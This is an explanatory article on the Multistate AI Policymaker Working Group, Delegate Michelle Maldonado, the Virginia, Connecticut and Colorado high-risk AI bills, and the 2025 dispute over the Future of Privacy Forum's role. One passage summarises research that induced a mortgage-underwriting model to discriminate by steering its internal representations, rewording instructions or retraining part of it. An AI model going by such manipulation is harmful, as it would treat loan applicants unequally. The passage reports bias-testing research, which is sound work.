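# Michelle Maldonado and the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group

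## How state lawmakers began working together on AI, 2022 to 2024

The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group is a network of lawmakers and officials from US states who began meeting in 2023 to discuss legislation on artificial intelligence (AI). James Maroney, a Democratic state senator from Connecticut, chairs it. Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat who sat in Virginia's House of Delegates from 2022 to May 2026, and Robert Rodriguez, a Democratic state senator from Colorado, served on its steering committee. Each of the three sponsored a similar bill against discrimination by automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps make decisions about things like jobs and loans. The Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank funded mostly by companies, convened the group until February 2025, and critics of state AI laws eventually asked how much of the bills was the lawmakers'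 own work.

### A technology lawyer in the Virginia legislature

According to Governing's *A Bipartisan Effort to Get Ahead of Fast-Moving Technology*, a summer 2023 profile, Maldonado worked as a technology lawyer at the internet provider AOL and then moved to its business side. She spent seven years there and ten in online education, then started a leadership and strategy firm. She entered the race for delegate two weeks before the filing deadline, beat the incumbent in the Democratic primary and won the seat in November 2021.

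In Maldonado's first session, delegates argued over a facial recognition bill, and she concluded that too few of them understood the technology. "Most legislators are generalists," she told Governing. She founded the legislature's Technology and Innovation Caucus, with a freshman Republican, Karen Greenhalgh, as vice chair. When automatic license plate readers came up for debate, the caucus took no side, and Maldonado found people for and against them to explain their views to the members. "We share information rather than positions," said Greenhalgh. The multistate group would later describe itself in similar terms.

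By October 2023 Maldonado belonged to that group too. In Pluribus News' *Absent federal action, states consider AI laws*, she said she wanted to start by identifying and regulating "high-risk" uses of AI, which could cause discrimination in fields such as health care and criminal justice.

### Algorithmic discrimination and the Lehigh mortgage study

Algorithmic discrimination is unlawful differential treatment or impact on a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. A protected group is a set of people who share a trait, such as race, sex or age, that the law forbids decision-makers to hold against them. Differential treatment might occur if a lender's software marked an applicant down for being Black. Differential impact might occur even if the software had no data on race, because it could turn down more Black applicants by relying on addresses or other details that correlate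 with race. An unequal result is not always unlawful. For example, lenders rely on credit scores, which put many minority applicants at a disadvantage, and courts have not treated that as forbidden in itself.

In October 2024, Maroney used mortgage lending as his example, citing a Lehigh University study. According to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, the study found Black applicants "more likely to be turned down for a home loan" than white applicants with identical finances. The study, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), tested language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, rather than banks' actual lending decisions.

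The researchers started with 1,000 real loan applications from 2022, which lenders had disclosed under federal law. They made six fictional versions of each, listing the applicant as Black or white and the credit score as 640, 715 or 790. Income, loan size and everything else stayed the same. They sent the 6,000 applications to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and asked whether to approve the loan and what interest rate to offer. They compared each application only with its own copies, so a consistent gap between the Black and white versions had to come from the stated race.

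GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for the Black versions of the applications and suggested interest rates about 35 basis points (0.35 of a percentage point) higher. Bowen and colleagues found that an extra 61 points of credit score raised the chance of approval by 4.3 percentage points, so a Black applicant needed about 120 extra points to close the gap. For applicants with weak credit scores, around 654, the approval gap grew to 13.3 percentage points. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, the August 2025 revision, gives 52 points instead of 120, but that figure is an average over several models, not a correction. All eight models in the study suggested higher rates for Black applicants, but their approval recommendations varied more. One version of GPT-4 and the larger of two Llama models from Meta showed no clear gap, and the smaller Llama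 approved everyone.

The law bars lenders from using race in these decisions, so a model used in real lending would more likely pick it up indirectly. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the entry for race with names that most people read as Black or white, the approval gap shrank to 1.3 percentage points and the rate gap to 10 basis points. Simply telling the models to "use no bias" removed the approval gap and cut the rate gap from 35 to 14 basis points. The researchers cautioned in 2024 that lenders were unlikely to use such a simple set-up, and National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* reported that lenders were not then relying on AI for key loan decisions. The study is good evidence for Maroney's concern that language models could perpetuate discrimination, but it doesn't show that Black borrowers were already being denied loans because of such models.

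Research on real lenders is harder to interpret. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending* (2024), an analysis of applications from 2018 and 2019, found that racial gaps in denials shrank by roughly half after controlling for other differences between applicants. Illegal discrimination and factors missing from the data could each explain part of the remaining gap. Bowen and colleagues found no racial gap in the rates real lenders charged after accounting for credit risk, but their sample for that test included only approved loans, so it could not show who had been refused.

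Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's newer Gemma-3 model 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a Black or white name, and found no racial gap in its decisions. The comparable Lehigh figure is the 1.3-point gap for names, which was already small, rather than the 8.5-point gap. But the two researchers, who work at the Bank of England, found that the model's internal representations of the two groups grew further apart from layer to layer. When they fed that difference back in at a sensitive layer, they could reverse nearly all the decisions in one direction. They also got the model to discriminate by rewording its instructions or retraining a tiny part of it.

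Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied a related problem with consumer complaints about financial firms. Two AI models rewrote each complaint in the styles of people of different ages, education and social class, under instructions to keep every fact. The same two models and a third then decided on a remedy for each version. The rates of monetary remedies differed between groups by at most half a percentage point, but two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6 to 6.3 percent of the time. The test did not include race, but it is still a reason to be careful with averages. A system can treat groups almost equally and still make arbitrary decisions about individuals, and a law against discrimination deals only with how groups are treated.

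### Why the states did not wait for Congress

In May 2023, US Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was still gathering a bipartisan group of senators to work on an AI law. "Congress must move quickly," he said, according to WFDD's *Schumer meets bipartisan group senators build coalition AI law*. State lawmakers planned on the assumption that Congress would not move quickly. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican who had joined the working group, spoke about the prospects for federal action that October, in the same week that the House of Representatives removed its Speaker. He said he had "zero faith" that it would come before his own legislature next met in 2025, or even by 2027, according to Pluribus News.

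Several members of the working group had already written state data privacy laws, because Congress had not passed a comprehensive one. Rodriguez got Colorado's law passed in 2021. Maroney got Connecticut's passed in 2022, after three years of effort according to Communications Daily's *Several States Preparing Comprehensive AI Bills for 2025* (2024), and Capriglione sponsored the Texas law of 2023. Virginia had passed its law in 2021, before Maldonado took office, and she hoped to update it.

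The lawmakers had learned from privacy legislation to start sooner. Capriglione complained that companies had collected vast amounts of data on every citizen while legislators waited. They had also learned that companies dislike a "patchwork" of differing state laws, which makes compliance costly for firms that operate nationally. Maroney told Pluribus News that lawmakers had heard this from the technology industry "loud and clear". The complaint has substance, since there were 20 state privacy laws by mid-2025, and a privacy lawyer in Morgan Lewis' *Top Data Privacy, AI Developments of 2025* (2025) described how hard companies found it to keep up with them.

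The privacy laws were also more alike than that number suggests. In *Back to the Future, Part II*, the law firm Constangy observed that the first ten had grown similar, with later states following Virginia and Colorado, and it expected early AI laws to serve as reference points in the same way. This gave legislators with AI bills a reason to consult each other before anyone filed. Maroney said states could agree on concepts and definitions, and each could still fit its bill to local needs. A federal law that overrode the state ones (preemption) would also end the patchwork, but no one in the group had the power to pass one.

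### From a plan in May 2023 to more than 200 lawmakers

Maroney first told Pluribus News in May 2023 that he meant to bring legislators together. According to Pluribus News' *Pluribus AM* (2023), ChatGPT had appeared too late to set the agenda for that year's legislative sessions, and California and Connecticut were the first states to consider rules for AI programs.

In August, lawmakers announced a task force at the National Conference of State Legislatures summit in Indianapolis, where a session on AI regulation overflowed into the hallway. Axios' *State lawmakers want tougher regulation of AI technology* (2023) named Maroney as a leader of the effort and quoted Rodriguez on its plans. The task force was very probably the first form of the working group, although the conference also had its own AI task force with some of the same members.

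The working group first met on 14 September 2023 for an overview of AI and its uses. Pluribus News' *AI spurs huddle of lawmakers from more than half of states* reported that the group included more than 60 legislators from nearly 30 states and planned to meet online every other week that fall. Within a month, the number of legislators had passed 90. On 21 October 2024, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) announced an expanded group of over 200 lawmakers from more than 45 states, along with a public web page.

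In December 2024, 62 lawmakers from 32 states, including Maldonado, called for state action on AI in an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They wrote, "We have been working together since 2022," but didn't cite a meeting or other event from that year. The likeliest explanation is that they were counting earlier, looser contacts. Maroney has said that the group grew out of the states' work on privacy laws, and Connecticut passed its own in 2022. The evidence still suggests that the working group became an organised body, with meetings and a convener, in 2023.

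Accounts of the group's purpose also changed over time. In August 2023, Axios reported that the task force would develop "legislation with unified language". By the end of that year, Pluribus News' *Q&A* with Maroney described a more modest goal of giving lawmakers a shared understanding of AI and some common definitions to use in their own bills. In February 2024, Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* reported that Maroney had created his new bill "with the help of" the group. Late that year, Government Technology reported Maroney as saying that members hoped more than a dozen states would pass AI bills in their next sessions. These accounts leave it unclear whether the group only studied AI together or also drafted legislation.

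### Procedure, and the part of the Future of Privacy Forum

The formal rules support the view that the group was a study circle. Any state senator, representative or public official could join, as could their current staff, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's October 2024 web page, *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*. Meetings alternated between open sessions, where outside experts spoke and took part in discussions, and closed sessions for lawmakers and staff. The group did not aim to advance particular policies. Members could file bills or circulate model texts on their own, but this did not mean that anyone else in the group endorsed them.

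All sessions ran under the Chatham House Rule, which FPF took to mean that participants would not share details of the conversations outside, even with other FPF staff. This helps politicians speak frankly, but the public cannot check what Maldonado or anyone else proposed or agreed to.

A steering committee of eleven chose the topics, agenda and speakers. Maroney chaired it, and Maldonado was its only member from Virginia. The group called the committee bipartisan, though Democrats outnumbered Republicans seven to three. The Republicans were Capriglione, Shelley Hughes of Alaska and Fiona McFarland of Florida, and the remaining member was an official from California's privacy agency.

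The Future of Privacy Forum is a non-profit whose members are mainly companies with an interest in privacy and AI rules. It had more than 220 member organisations in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2026). Corporate membership starts at $35,000, which buys a seat on the advisory board and detailed tracking of state legislation, and the top level costs $100,000 or more, according to its *Member levels benefits*. Foundations also contribute, and federal agencies have funded research on ways to share data without exposing it. Jules Polonetsky, its chief executive, said in February 2025 that over 90 percent of its funding was private and that no government grant had paid for the working group.

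When FPF opened a Center for AI in 2024, Maroney, the working group's chairman, also joined the center's leadership council, alongside executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as well as academics and regulators.

FPF described itself as a neutral facilitator. Polonetsky (2025) wrote in *2025 May be the Year of AI Legislation* that several lawmakers had asked FPF in 2023 to arrange conversations with experts, and that it neither pressed them towards any particular approach nor drafted any bills. FPF said it helped the steering committee find speakers, and that its corporate members had no access to the group unless the committee invited one of them to present. Maroney later gave the same account, telling Privacy Daily that FPF was "purely providing administrative support" (*Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills*, 2025).

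FPF did state one preference. Polonetsky hoped the conversations would lead to "more convergent approaches" across the states, and he thought a federal standard would be even better. Both Maroney and the companies that funded FPF wanted convergence, so this preference does not show who was leading whom, a question critics would press in early 2025.

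## What the Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut bills had in common

Between January 2024 and early 2025, Maldonado, Maroney and Rodriguez sponsored five bills on high-risk AI systems: two in Virginia, two in Connecticut and one in Colorado. The bills defined a high-risk system as one that makes a "consequential decision" about someone, or contributes to that decision to the degree each bill specifies. A consequential decision materially affects a person's access to things like a job, a loan, housing, education or health care. The bills gave one set of duties to developers, which build or substantially modify systems, and another to deployers, which use them to make decisions about people.

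### Which bill came first

Maldonado filed HB 747, the earliest of the five bills, on 9 January 2024. Its official text is the Virginia General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024). On 5 February, a House committee postponed the bill until 2025 and attached a rewritten version, according to *Artificial Intelligence Developer Act; established, civil penalty* (2024), a page on the legislation-tracking website Open States.

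The full text of SB 2, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), appeared on 21 February. The state Senate passed an amended version on 24 April by 24 votes to 12, with Democrats in favour and Republicans against, according to the Connecticut Senate Democrats' *Senator Maroney Leads Advancement of Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2024). The bill did not become law.

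Rodriguez introduced Colorado SB 205, the Colorado AI Act, in April. It passed the Senate on 3 May and the House on 8 May, and the governor signed it on 17 May, according to Open States' *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It was the first of the bills to become law.

Maldonado introduced a new bill, HB 2094, on 7 January 2025. Open States' *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025) records that the House passed it 51 to 47, the Senate passed it with changes 21 to 19, and the House accepted those changes 52 to 46 on 20 February. Maroney introduced a new SB 2 in Connecticut the same year.

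### Who borrowed from whom

The dates might suggest that Connecticut copied Virginia in early 2024, and the two bills did share passages. Both described AI as technology that performs tasks "normally associated with human intelligence or perception". Both also required generative AI (the kind that produces text or images) to reach "appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety, and cybersecurity", a list that two people are unlikely to have written independently.

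HB 747 seems to be a cut-down version of a longer draft, because it referred to the duties of search engines and social media platforms "as described in this chapter", although no section gave them any. Connecticut could have worked from the same draft. The working group had been meeting for almost four months when Maldonado filed her bill, so its members had had time to exchange drafts. Virginia and Connecticut may also have used outside models, such as the European Union's AI Act.

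*Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024), from CBIA, Connecticut's main business association, reported that SB 2 also contained many recommendations from the state's own AI Working Group, which was separate from the multistate group.

The evidence that Colorado borrowed from Connecticut is much stronger. Rodriguez's original version of SB 205, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), followed Connecticut's February text almost clause by clause. It had the same list of protected traits, including reproductive health and limited proficiency in English. In both bills, the main duties began on 1 July 2025, and for the first year companies would get 60 days to fix a violation before the state could take them to court.

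The Connecticut and Colorado bills differed in one important phrase. Connecticut's counted a system as high-risk if it was a "controlling factor" in a decision, while Colorado's required only a "substantial factor", which is easier to meet. Colorado's bill had its phrase from the start, while Connecticut's still said "controlling factor" after an amendment on 17 April, according to CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024). This suggests that Colorado used "substantial factor" first, although Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in the Future of Privacy Forum report *U.S. State AI Legislation*, credited Connecticut with introducing it. Connecticut may have adopted the phrase in a final amendment a week later, and its 2025 bill used it.

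The law firm Greenberg Traurig called Virginia's 2025 bill, HB 2094, "closely modeled" on the Colorado AI Act. Maldonado also kept part of her earlier bill, HB 747, which applied to a system only if its intended purpose was to reach consequential decisions autonomously or to be a "controlling factor" in them. A summary by the law firm Hunton (2025) shows that HB 2094 kept the words about intention and autonomy but replaced "controlling" with "substantial".

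### Definitions, and the argument over "substantial factor"

Connecticut's February 2024 text defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified" differential treatment or impact. Colorado changed the word to "unlawful", and both Virginia bills also covered only illegal discrimination. The word "unjustified" might have let Connecticut challenge some practices that existing law allowed.

According to Rice and colleagues, lawmakers had the most trouble deciding how large a role AI must play in a decision for the law to apply. Companies argued that a broad test would cover calculators, spreadsheets and scheduling software. Civil rights groups argued that a narrow test would let a company escape the law by having an employee rubber-stamp whatever the software recommended. The "substantial factor" test was a compromise that neither side supported.

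The civil rights groups had some evidence from New York City, where a law on hiring software covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Rice and colleagues cite an investigation of 391 employers there, which found that only 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted the notices to applicants. These figures suggest that a law with an unclear threshold is easy to ignore, but they don't show how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used such software at all.

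Colorado's legislature settled on a fairly broad meaning of "substantial factor." The introduced bill defined it as a "key factor" in a person's decision. Under the enacted version, the AI's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of changing the outcome.

### Duties of care, paperwork and enforcement

The Connecticut and Colorado bills required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. If a company followed the procedures in the bill, a court would assume it had used reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise (a "rebuttable presumption"). HB 747 put the duty of care on deployers alone and required developers only to supply information.

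California lawmakers were considering a different approach. Earlier versions of their bill, AB 2930, prohibited the use of tools that resulted in algorithmic discrimination. Rice and colleagues noted that a flat ban is more likely to make a company liable no matter how careful it has been. Industry representatives therefore preferred a duty of care, but consumer advocates worried that such a duty was weaker than ordinary civil rights law.

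Developers had to give deployers documents explaining a system's purpose and known limitations, how they had evaluated it, and what they had done about the risk of discrimination. Deployers needed this information because a business often cannot see how a vendor trained the product it buys. In Connecticut and Colorado, developers also had to publish a summary of the high-risk systems they offered. If they learned that a system had caused discrimination, they had 90 days to tell the attorney general and the deployers they knew of.

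The bills required deployers to run a risk management program and write an impact assessment reviewing the system's purpose, its risks of discrimination and the safeguards against them. All three referred to the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Virginia's HB 747 required a program "at least as stringent" as that framework or another recognised one, while the Connecticut and Colorado bills required a program that was reasonable in light of the framework. Deployers also had to tell people when using a high-risk system to make a decision about them.

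HB 747 went no further than this notice. Connecticut's April 2024 amendment added a right to appeal an unfavourable decision, with human review where technically feasible, and Colorado's final law also included an appeal.

All three bills exempted trade secrets from disclosure. Colorado's exempted common tools such as spreadsheets and spell-checkers, unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one. It also allowed companies to test their own systems for bias and to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity. Rice and colleagues traced these last two exemptions to a model bill that the Lawyers' Committee, a civil rights organisation, published in December 2023. The states' shared language therefore drew on the work of civil rights groups as well as other legislatures.

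All three bills left enforcement to the state attorney general. For a few weeks in spring 2024, Connecticut's bill also let individuals complain to the state's human rights commission. CBIA objected that this was "a back-door private right of action", meaning a way for individuals to bring cases themselves, and the April amendment removed it. Colorado's law and Connecticut's bill still let people sue under existing laws, including anti-discrimination laws. Virginia's HB 747 set a fine of up to $1,000 per violation, or $1,000 to $10,000 if it was willful. Connecticut's bill treated a violation as an unfair trade practice.

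All five bills covered decisions about jobs, education, lending, housing, insurance and health care. The table shows where their scope and timing differed.

| Bill | Systems covered | Other decisions covered | Start of main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia HB 747 (January 2024) | Intended to make the decision or be a controlling factor | Criminal justice | 1 July 2026 for deployers |
| Connecticut SB 2 (February 2024) | Makes the decision or is a controlling factor | Criminal justice, essential goods, government and legal services | 1 July 2025 |
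| Colorado SB 205 (as enacted, May 2024) | Makes the decision or is a substantial factor | Essential government services and legal services | 1 February 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 (as passed, February 2025) | Intended to make the decision or be a substantial factor | Includes parole, probation and pardons | 1 July 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 2 (2025) | Makes the decision or is a substantial factor | Essential government services and legal services | 1 October 2026 |

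The 2025 Connecticut bill also added a third party, the "integrator", and gave it a duty of reasonable care alongside developers and deployers, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### A hiring tool in Colorado and Virginia

A hiring example shows what the Virginia and Colorado legislatures had agreed to before Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094 in March 2025 and Colorado replaced its law in 2026. A large employer buys software that scores job applications, and its recruiter interviews only the applicants with high scores.

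Under the Colorado AI Act as passed in 2024, the software would be a high-risk system even though the recruiter made the final choice, because the law covered any score or recommendation that someone used "as a basis" for a consequential decision. The vendor would be the developer and the employer the deployer. If the employer changed the software in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, it would become a developer too.

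The vendor would have to explain what kind of data it had used to train the software, how it had tested for discrimination and how the employer should monitor the results. The employer would use this information in its impact assessment, which it would have to repeat every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It would also have to keep the records for at least three years after it stopped using the software.

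Before using the software to score applicants, the employer would have to tell them about it and describe it in plain language. A rejected applicant could learn the main reasons for the decision, how much the software contributed to it, what data the software used, and where that data came from. If the software had misread the applicant's work history, for instance, the applicant could correct the error and appeal.

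The lawyers Levi and Ridgway (2025) reported in *Veto of Virginia AI Bill Raises Questions* that critics said such bills would produce a lot of documents and have little practical effect. This criticism partly applies to Colorado's impact assessment. The employer had to list "any metrics" it used to evaluate the software, but the law did not prescribe a statistical test, such as a comparison of rejection rates for Black and white applicants. The separate annual review was more demanding. It was meant to ensure that the software was not causing discrimination, and it is hard to see how an employer could do that without comparing results for different groups.

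HB 2094, which covered employment decisions, would have treated the same software in much the same way. The vendor would have had to document the software's intended use, risks and performance, and the employer would have needed a risk management policy and an impact assessment. Only the attorney general could have enforced these duties, with penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Virginia Legislature Passes High-Risk AI Regulation Bill* (2025). The attorney general could first have given a company 45 days to fix the problem, according to Greenberg Traurig.

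Colorado's law and HB 2094 could have produced different results if the recruiter had used a general-purpose chatbot instead of specialist software to rank the applications. Colorado's law covered systems according to what they did in use, so it would have covered the chatbot. HB 2094 covered systems "intended" to make such decisions or be a substantial factor in them, and the employer could have argued that nobody had built the chatbot for hiring.

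The February 2024 rewrite of HB 747, Virginia's *High-risk Artificial Intelligence Developer Act* (2024), listed employment among the decisions it covered, but it protected "consumers" and excluded from that term anyone acting in "a commercial or employment context". An employer could have used that definition to argue that the bill did not protect job applicants.

### The December 2024 letter and Maldonado's part

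Maldonado, Rodriguez and Maroney signed the open letter of December 2024, as did the Republicans Capriglione and Hughes. The signatories said they all believed that state AI policy should rest on strong data privacy laws, that people have a right to know when AI is making a consequential decision about their lives, and that humans should be able to oversee systems that make important decisions or manage critical infrastructure.

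The bills' rules on notice and appeal fit these beliefs well. But none of the three beliefs mentions discrimination, although other parts of the letter warned of bias and listed Colorado's law among the states' achievements. A lawmaker could sign the letter without supporting a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination.

The IAPP letter also went further than the working group's description of itself as a forum that did not advance particular policies. "We are working together on legislation for 2025," the signatories wrote. They planned to release draft models by the beginning of January and to collect comments on them in online sessions. They added the group's usual disclaimer that a model by some members did not imply endorsement by the others. Maldonado filed HB 2094 on 7 January, which fits this timetable, but the date alone does not prove that her bill was one of the planned models.

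On 18 April 2024, while the Connecticut and Colorado bills were both before their legislatures, Maldonado joined their sponsors, Maroney and Rodriguez, at a public forum on AI regulation, along with Capriglione and Hughes. Rice and colleagues described the forum's topic as bipartisan state efforts and "coordination".

In January 2025, Virginia Mercury's *These bills would regulate high-risk artificial intelligence use in Virginia* reported that Maldonado and state senator Lashrecse Aird, who had also signed the letter, were sponsoring legislation on high-risk AI with the backing of Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science.

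Maldonado's seat on the steering committee and her signature on the letter show that she was among the people coordinating this legislation. The bills' texts are better evidence of what she borrowed. They show that her 2025 bill drew on Colorado's law. Her 2024 bill shared passages with Maroney's, but the texts don't show whether she, Maroney or someone else wrote those passages first.

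## The dispute over who shaped the bills, January to April 2025

By mid-January 2025, HB 2094 was one of 11 similar bills in seven states, according to *The New Wave of Comprehensive Consumer Protection AI Bills* (2025) by MultiState, which tracks state legislation. MultiState traced the bills to Maroney's 2024 proposal and the Colorado law, and then to the working group's regular video calls. It reported that members planned to file versions in "at least a dozen or two states". Three months earlier, Miller (2024), in *More AI legislative proposals coming from US states*, had found no uniform model for lawmakers to copy.

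On 27 January, the group took comments on such a model at two public sessions streamed on YouTube. The agenda, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Public Feedback Sessions for Multi-State AI Policy Working Group* (2025), listed a "High-Risk AI" framework, based on legislation that Maroney and Rodriguez had drafted, and the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (TRAIGA), which it credited to Capriglione. The Consumer Federation of America testified that day, and its *CFA Testifies on State AI Legislation Model to Multistate Group of Lawmakers* (2025) described the High-Risk AI text as a framework "for other state lawmakers to use". So members of the group did share a template, even though the group endorsed no bill. Critics disagreed about who was behind the template.

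### Borrowing from the EU AI Act

Dean Ball, who writes the technology policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued in February 2025 that the bills imported major parts of the European Union's AI Act. Both the EU law and the state bills singled out high-risk uses in much the same industries, and both required deployers to manage risks and write impact assessments. Ball's best evidence was that the EU law and HB 2094 both exempted a system from the high-risk category if it served one of the same four purposes.

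| EU AI Act | Virginia HB 2094 |
|---|---|
| "perform a narrow procedural task" | The same words |
| "improve the result of a previously completed human activity" | The same words |
| Detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, but not replace or influence a human assessment without proper human review | Detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them |
| Prepare for an assessment relevant to one of the law's listed uses | Prepare for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision |

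The final text of HB 2094, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), contains all four exemptions, so Ball was right that some of its language was European. But exemptions narrow a law, and Virginia made the third easier to use by leaving out the EU's condition about human review. The rest of the bill drew more on American sources. Its central duty concerned discrimination that was already unlawful in the United States, and it directed deployers to follow the federal risk framework or a comparable standard. Ball acknowledged some of this mixture, describing the result as EU policy with "American center-left quirks".

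Polonetsky replied on 25 February, in a statement on the Future of Privacy Forum's website, that FPF "does not work to import European-style regulation into US states". The statement addressed FPF's aims but did not explain how the EU's words had reached Virginia. Some in the software industry seemed comfortable with the resemblance. Abbate (2025), in *Testimony of Bethany Abbate*, spoke to the working group on behalf of the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group. She listed TRAIGA's similarity to Colorado's law, the federal framework and EU rules before saying what she wanted changed.

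Ball also tried to estimate what the bills would cost. He cited estimates for the European Union's AI Act from the Center for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Made before ChatGPT's release, they found that the law could add up to 17 percent to a company's spending on AI, though 5 to 15 percent was more typical. Ball thought the spread of general-purpose chatbots could push the cost higher.

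The 17 percent figure is a poor estimate of what HB 2094 would have cost. It was the top of the range for a different law, and the main duties in Virginia's bill would have applied only to high-risk systems, which might account for a small part of a company's AI spending. HB 2094 also exempted insurers under state supervision and many uses of AI in health care, and it treated banks as compliant if their regulators had rules or guidance on such systems.

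Ball was wrong about lawsuits in Virginia. He said anyone would be able to sue there and in New Mexico, and warned that lawsuits were especially likely in both states. The 27 January committee version of Maldonado's bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025), already ruled out private suits, and so did the final text.

Ball argued more broadly that civil rights and consumer protection law could already deal with discriminatory software after it caused harm. He pointed out that a Washington Post survey of police departments had found only eight false arrests due to facial recognition. He also described a more damaging case, in which hospital software recommended less care for Black patients because it had learned from records of past spending, which had been lower for them. Ball thought the software was badly designed but didn't justify a new compliance system. But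 people can hardly use existing law to challenge a decision if they don't know that software contributed to it. The bills' notice requirements addressed that problem, though a much shorter law could have done so too.

### FPF, its federal grants and the Texas bill

On 24 January, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, asked Polonetsky on social media about FPF's role in promoting the legislation. Polonetsky answered that FPF was a "neutral facilitator", according to a news report excerpted in the R Street Institute's *Cruz calls out nonprofit that received federal grants for ‘hiding’ work*.

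Ball found this hard to believe. He noted in Hyperdimensional that nearly every legislator on the steering committee had introduced a bill of this kind, often with identical passages. FPF staff had written broadly supportive articles about the bills, and legislators had publicly thanked the staff for their work. But he wrote that it was "impossible to say who 'led'" the effort, and he did not claim that the companies funding FPF supported the bills. His evidence makes it likely that FPF was sympathetic to the legislation, but it doesn't show that FPF wrote any of it, since lawmakers who met every other week could have copied from each other.

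Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir and chairman of the Cicero Institute, a policy group, made a stronger accusation in an opinion piece for Fox News (2025). He wrote that federal agencies had committed nearly $5 million to FPF over three fiscal years, and that nonprofits like FPF were "busy drafting state bills" that mirrored President Biden's agenda. Lonsdale cited public records for the funding, but his only evidence for the drafting was the similarity of bills in Texas, Virginia, Connecticut and Colorado, whose sponsors he called "connected to FPF".

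In his statement of 25 February, Polonetsky said the grants supported training on cross-border data flows and work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers use sensitive data without exposing it. He said no grant had paid for any of FPF's work on state legislation, and he denied that FPF had played any role in TRAIGA. He didn't repeat that denial for the other states' bills, although he had written earlier that FPF drafted no legislation for the group.

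Polonetsky announced in the same statement that FPF would stop supporting the working group. He said he did not want "misperceptions" about the group to affect how people saw FPF's wider mission.

The dispute continued without the group's convener. On 7 April, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Polonetsky a letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published. Cruz asked for the names of everyone at FPF who had worked with the group since January 2024, a list of its meetings and participants, and documents about two federal grants. He set a deadline of 21 April.

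Cruz had good evidence that FPF had changed how it described the grants. In February 2024, FPF announced that the money would "Advance White House Executive Order of Artificial Intelligence", meaning Biden's order. After President Trump revoked that order and told agencies to end "equity-related" grants, FPF retitled the announcement to mention privacy-enhancing technologies instead. Cruz cited an archived copy of the original. He suggested that FPF might have left the working group for the same reason, which is possible, but FPF also left after a month of public criticism.

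The retitled announcement does not show that the grants paid for work on state bills. Cruz wrote in his letter that one of them funded a research network for "Privacy Preserving Data Sharing and Analytics", which matches Polonetsky's description. FPF received both grants in February 2024, five months after the working group first met. Federal money for one project can free up money for another, but FPF's funding was mostly private, so it could probably have run a series of online meetings without the federal grants.

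A footnote in Cruz's letter said HB 2094, TRAIGA and the Colorado AI Act were "developed with FPF's assistance", but cited no source. The accompanying Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*, called FPF "a key player in the creation of" TRAIGA, also without evidence.

FPF gave a more specific account of TRAIGA. Polonetsky said that Capriglione had worked on the bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that Trump's agriculture secretary, Brooke Rollins, used to lead, and had described his local hearings and drafting process at one of its events. The January agenda, which predated Cruz's accusation, also named Capriglione as the drafter. Both accounts come from FPF, but a false story about a prominent conservative organisation would have been easy to expose. Capriglione probably still drew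 on his colleagues' work, since he sat on the steering committee and Abbate found his bill largely in line with Colorado's law.

FPF's involvement went beyond finding speakers. In its 2024 report on state legislation, FPF said it had "directly engaged with state policymakers on numerous proposals", and Cruz cited comments it sent to Connecticut's legislature on SB 2 in February 2024, a week after the bill's text appeared. Maroney later described FPF's support as purely administrative, which seems to understate at least its wider work with legislators. But advising on a bill is different from drafting it, and none of these critics produced a draft, an email or a witness to show that FPF had written one.

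The documents Cruz requested could have settled the matter, but FPF does not appear to have published a reply. Cruz also complained that FPF would not name the group's members beyond its steering committee. Sixty-two lawmakers had identified themselves by signing the open letter the IAPP published in December 2024, but they were fewer than a third of the membership.

### Workday's model bill and the consumer groups

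Labour and consumer groups had the opposite complaint, that the bills were too weak, and they blamed companies. In March 2024, a reporter for the news site The Record obtained a confidential model bill from Workday, which sells human resources software to more than half of the Fortune 500. According to The Record's *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, bills in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington closely resembled central parts of the model bill.

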